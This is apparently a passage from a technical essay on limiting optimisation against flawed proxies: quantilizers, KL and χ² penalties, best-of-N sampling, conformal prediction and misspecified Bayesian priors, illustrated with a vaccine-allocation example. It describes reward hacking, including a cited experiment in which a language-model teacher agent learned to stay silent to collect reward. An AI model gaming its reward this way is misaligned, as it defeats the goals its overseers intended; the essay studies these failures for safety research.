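The quantilizers got more true reward than the proxy maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly outperformed plain imitation only on Hopper, although the paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines. The Hopper win came from a value of q outside the range of 0.125 to 0.5 given in the description of the methods. The plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

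In theory, quantilizing should have done best in Video Pinball, the only task where true reward can't exceed the proxy, but it didn't, perhaps because there was too little data. At q = 0.01, the best fraction contains about 38 demonstrations for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball. The Hopper network also used the average of its predicted movements instead of drawing one at random, so the cap on probabilities didn't strictly hold. These results are decent evidence that copying better demonstrations can help, but they hardly test the quantilal guarantee.

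### Disasters in the baseline

A quantilizer whose baseline is human behaviour may cause disasters up to 1/q times as often as people do. Whether it does depends on how the proxy scores the harmful actions. A plan that would lose half of a clinic's vaccine also has a lower predicted benefit, so a quantilizer will tend to drop it. It multiplies the harms that the proxy misses or rewards. A designer who can recognise the actions that cause these harms can remove them from the baseline beforehand, but could probably have corrected the proxy as well.

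Even harmless errors can displace good plans. Suppose the ministry has records of thousands of plans, where one in ten is worth 10 and the rest are worth 5. One plan in a hundred, regardless of its quality, has a data error that adds between 50 and 150 to its score, with an average of 100.

| Share of plans kept | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Top 50% | 8 | 6 |
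| Top 10.9% | 18.8 | 9.6 |
| Top 2% | 57.75 | 7.75 |
| Top 1% | 105.5 | 5.5 |

The top 1% consists entirely of plans with data errors, which are no better than average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of actions scoring above a threshold returns to the baseline's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then do no better than imitation. If the errors have very light tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit.

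If the ministry knows η, the quantilal rule selects the best available share in this example, the top 10.9%. The average overstatement is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the guarantee for each share q is the average score minus 1/q, which here equals the average true value.

### Very small fractions

A quantilizer comes to resemble a maximiser as q approaches zero, but a quantilal agent with a continuous baseline never has a reason to make q that small. The top fraction q contributes q times its average utility to the baseline's average. If the baseline's average is finite, this contribution shrinks to zero as q does. For small q, the penalty η/q therefore far outweighs the top fraction's average utility, and the guarantee falls towards minus infinity.

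The danger comes from setting q by hand or underestimating η. Suppose the true η for the ten plans is 0.9, but the ministry believes it is 0.09. It chooses plan 10, believing this guarantees 9.1 when it really guarantees 1. If the ministry believes η is 9, it follows the baseline, which really guarantees 4.6. Using the correct η would guarantee 6.25, so the tenfold underestimate loses 5.25 and the tenfold overestimate loses 1.65. Because underestimating loses more, a ministry that is unsure of η should guess high.

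A quantilizer also resembles an optimiser that can output only a few bits. Given a numbered list of random draws from the baseline, an optimiser needs only about n bits to give the number of a strategy from the best fraction 2⁻ⁿ, because such a strategy appears about once in every 2ⁿ draws. This optimiser gets about as much proxy utility as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. A critic could argue that if restricting an agent's output isn't enough to make it safe, quantilizing isn't either.

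The resemblance is real, but this optimiser takes the best of about 2ⁿ draws from the baseline, so before the draws are made it is subject to a cap similar to the quantilizer's. The objection is stronger if the agent's few bits can encode any short computer program. A program that builds a maximiser might be quite short, but people would almost never write it, so it would be much more common in a baseline of random programs than in a baseline of human behaviour. The designer therefore needs a baseline that doesn't favour strategies just because they are simple, and a baseline that a machine has learned from examples may favour simple strategies in this way.

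### A baseline learned from examples

An agent often has only a model of its baseline. Write ζ̂(a) for the probability that the model gives to action a, and ζ(a) for the real one. Then

ξ(a)/ζ(a) = [ξ(a)/ζ̂(a)] × [ζ̂(a)/ζ(a)].

A quantilizer limits how far its action probabilities can exceed those of its baseline model, but not how far the model's probabilities can exceed the real ones. The usual training for predictive models heavily penalises giving a low probability to something people do, but hardly penalises giving a low probability to something they never do. If a model gives 0.1% to an action that nobody takes, its average log loss rises by only about 0.001. A 0.01-quantilizer that uses this model may then take the action 10% of the time, which makes the maximum ratio of its probabilities to the real ones infinite, because the action's real probability is zero.

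*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that careful Bayesian learning makes this problem hard to avoid. It considers an agent with a KL penalty whose baseline is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted person's behaviour, with more prior weight on shorter programs. For every hypothesis about the person, another makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward. Observations before the event can't distinguish the two. If a short program can describe the event and the reward, the second hypothesis keeps appreciable weight. The agent can then adopt a nearly reward-maximising policy after the event with a modest KL divergence from the baseline, however carefully the person would have behaved.

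Cohen and Hutter's agent with a mentor relied on a similar construction for its safety. More training data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The experiment used the language model Mixtral as the baseline for an agent that plays a teacher. The agent's reward was higher when the student, also played by Mixtral, replied with positive sentiment. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model better than the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time.

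Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations, or about one in e¹⁰, would have a teacher who keeps silent in this way. If they are right, the agent is further from real teachers than from the model of them. Their guess is reasonable, but they didn't measure it. They also did only seven training runs, and discarded one because the agent had learned too little. A budget of 10 nats is also large for a quantilizer, since a 0.01-quantilizer's KL divergence never exceeds log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

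One remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability found in any of them. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is in the set, the imitator's probability for an action, ζ̂(a), never exceeds the person's, ζ(a), so an agent that keeps the action's probability within some multiple of ζ̂(a) also keeps it within the same multiple of ζ(a). This would work for a quantilizer too, though it might have to ask for help very often. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation to the imitator, and the guarantee assumes that the set included the true model from the start.

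### Evidence on related penalties

Most of the evidence about staying near a baseline comes from KL and χ² penalties, which rest on stronger assumptions about rare errors than the quantilal penalty does. Kwa and colleagues show how a KL penalty fails when those assumptions are false. Suppose the baseline's scores are heavy-tailed, exceeding t with probability 1/t². A policy raises the probability of a score above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ and otherwise follows the baseline. This adds at least 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If the extreme scores are errors, the agent has gained nothing, and a higher threshold would give the same increase in score for an even smaller penalty. The policy's maximum ratio to the baseline is 10 million, so a quantilal agent would reject it unless η were tiny.

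They tested two real reward models, with up to 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 chatbot-generated texts looked light-tailed. Scores for 30,000 random strings looked light-tailed for one model and were ambiguous for the other. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These results suggest that heavy tails weren't a serious problem for these two models, although the tail of the scores is only indirect evidence about the tail of the errors.

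Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their penalties on a chatbot, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The baseline's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The usual KL penalty gave 16.81 and a χ² penalty gave 16.94. Both prevented the drop, but the difference between them is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27.

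Staying near the baseline can also mean giving up most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic simulation, the true reward was −12.26 for the baseline, −10.24 for the policy with the best penalty and −2.65 for a policy trained on the true reward, so the penalised policy closed only about a fifth of the gap. In the glucose simulation, the policy with the best penalty closed about 86% of the corresponding gap. χ² isn't always the better choice, since the best penalty in the pandemic simulation was KL on states, which did better than either χ² penalty on occupancy.

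The χ² guarantee depends on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true utility under the baseline. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve the maximin problem over every reward function with a given r. Let G be a policy's gain in average proxy reward over the baseline, in standard deviations of the proxy. Its gain in true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then at least

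r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

For the mixture of the top four vaccination plans, G is 1.04 and χ² is 1.5. With r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.66, compared with 0.57 from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. With r = 0.5, it is −0.03, so a ministry that thinks r is 0.9 when it is really 0.5 has no guarantee of improvement. In five simulated environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the older one. This is partly because it optimises the worst case directly, but its average returns were also higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations.

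Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when an agent takes the highest-scoring of N draws from its baseline in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* A larger N makes it more likely that the draws include a good answer, but also that the highest-scoring draw has a badly wrong score. Ignoring constants, the loss from wrong scores can be as large as √N × ε, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error under the baseline. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.1 for 100 draws and 1 for 10,000. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

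One proposed sampling method implements a χ² penalty, and drawing more samples doesn't weaken its guarantee. Best-of-N sampling can nearly match it when some very good policy has a small maximum probability ratio to the baseline and the designer sets N close to that ratio. But the designer may not know the ratio, and it may differ from question to question.

### Sets that miss the truth

A maxmin agent has a similar problem with its set of priors. The agent may be too pessimistic if the set is too large, and the guarantee can fail without warning if it is too small. Suppose the ministry is sure that its vaccine blocks transmission with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. It vaccinates schoolchildren first, which seems to guarantee an expected utility of at least 50. If the true probability is 0.2, the expected utility is only 26, while vaccinating older people first would have given 42.

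The agent can still get a weaker guarantee if it knows how much probability its set misses. Let v be the lowest expected utility within the set. If the true distribution is a mixture that gives weight 1 − α to a member of the set and α to something else, expected utility is at least

(1 − α)v + α × (the act's lowest utility in any state).

In the example, α is 0.6 and the bound is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26. The difficulty is finding a reliable value for α.

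In some settings, conformal prediction can give the agent a set of outcomes with a guaranteed probability of containing the true one. It requires a predictive model and a batch of past cases that the model wasn't trained on. In the simplest version, the agent scores how badly the model predicted each case and finds the score that a fraction 1 − α of the cases don't exceed, with a small correction for the size of the batch. For a new case, the set includes every outcome whose score is no higher than that threshold. It contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is, provided that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely.

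How an agent should use such a set depends on what it wants. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that wants the highest utility it can guarantee with probability 1 − α should choose the act with the best worst case inside the set. An agent that maximises expected utility has less use for a set. If its forecasts are calibrated, so that events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, no rule based on those forecasts does better on average than acting as if they were correct.

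Ignoring outcomes outside the set is dangerous when they could be disastrous. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, let an adversary place up to α of the probability outside. The worst expected loss of an action is then

L_in + α × max(L_out − L_in, 0),

where L_in and L_out are its largest losses inside and outside the set. They tested the rule on chest X-rays with these losses:

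| Diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 70 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

If the set contains only "normal", a doctor who considers only the set takes no action. Under the new rule, the worst expected loss is 100α for taking no action and 6 for ordering more tests, so the doctor should order tests when α is above 0.06.

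Over 20 random splits, the rule that ignores outcomes outside the set did much worse as α grew, while Wang and Dobriban's rule stayed stable and almost never made the most harmful choices. When Wang and Dobriban divided the largest losses by ten, the two rules behaved almost identically on the standard conformal sets.

The coverage guarantee is an average over all cases, so a 95% set may miss the correct diagnosis for far more than 5% of patients with a rare condition. The guarantee also requires many comparable past cases. A hospital has thousands of X-rays, but a ministry facing a new strain may have no exchangeable cases, which leaves it with much the same problem as having no defensible set of priors.

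### When every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian can become almost certain of something false when the prior excludes the truth. In the school study, the ministry expects a low infection count in 60% of schools if the vaccine blocks transmission and in 20% if it doesn't. Suppose the vaccine doesn't block transmission, but 45% of schools report low counts because the season is mild, which neither hypothesis allows for.

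Each low count multiplies the odds that the vaccine blocks transmission by 3, and each high count halves them. After 45 low counts and 55 high ones, the odds have grown by a factor of about 82,000. A ministry that began with a probability of 0.4 now puts the odds at about 55,000 to 1 in favour of blocking. It therefore vaccinates schoolchildren first, expecting a utility of 90, but the actual utility is 10.

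More data would only make the ministry more confident in the blocking hypothesis. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth in KL divergence. Here that is the blocking hypothesis, because its prediction of 60% is closer to the true 45% than 20% is. A hypothesis can predict infection counts better than the others and still be the worst one for choosing a plan. The Bayesian limit on regret doesn't help either, because the prior gives the true environment zero weight.

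Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen later found a different failure in regression problems where the assumptions about noise are wrong. A simple model in the prior predicts well, but the Bayesian gives more and more weight to complicated models that predict worse. They recommend slowing the learning by raising each likelihood to a power below 1 before updating. This can work well when the prior contains a useful model. In the vaccine example it would only delay the mistake, because the evidence would still favour blocking.

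A set of priors over the same two hypotheses gives no protection. If the ministry's initial probabilities for blocking ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, even the most sceptical prior would update to odds of about 20,000 to 1. The ministry would need a set that also allows for different infection rates under each hypothesis, and it might not think to include a mild season.

A quantilizer with the same false belief would do less damage if its baseline is sound. Suppose the regional offices have started with schoolchildren 10% of the time and with older people 90%. A ministry that quantilizes with q = 1/2 starts with schoolchildren at most 20% of the time, however certain it is of its model. Its true expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40 = 34, compared with 37 for the baseline and 10 for the Bayesian. But if the vaccine did block transmission, the quantilizer would get only 58, while the Bayesian would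 get 90.
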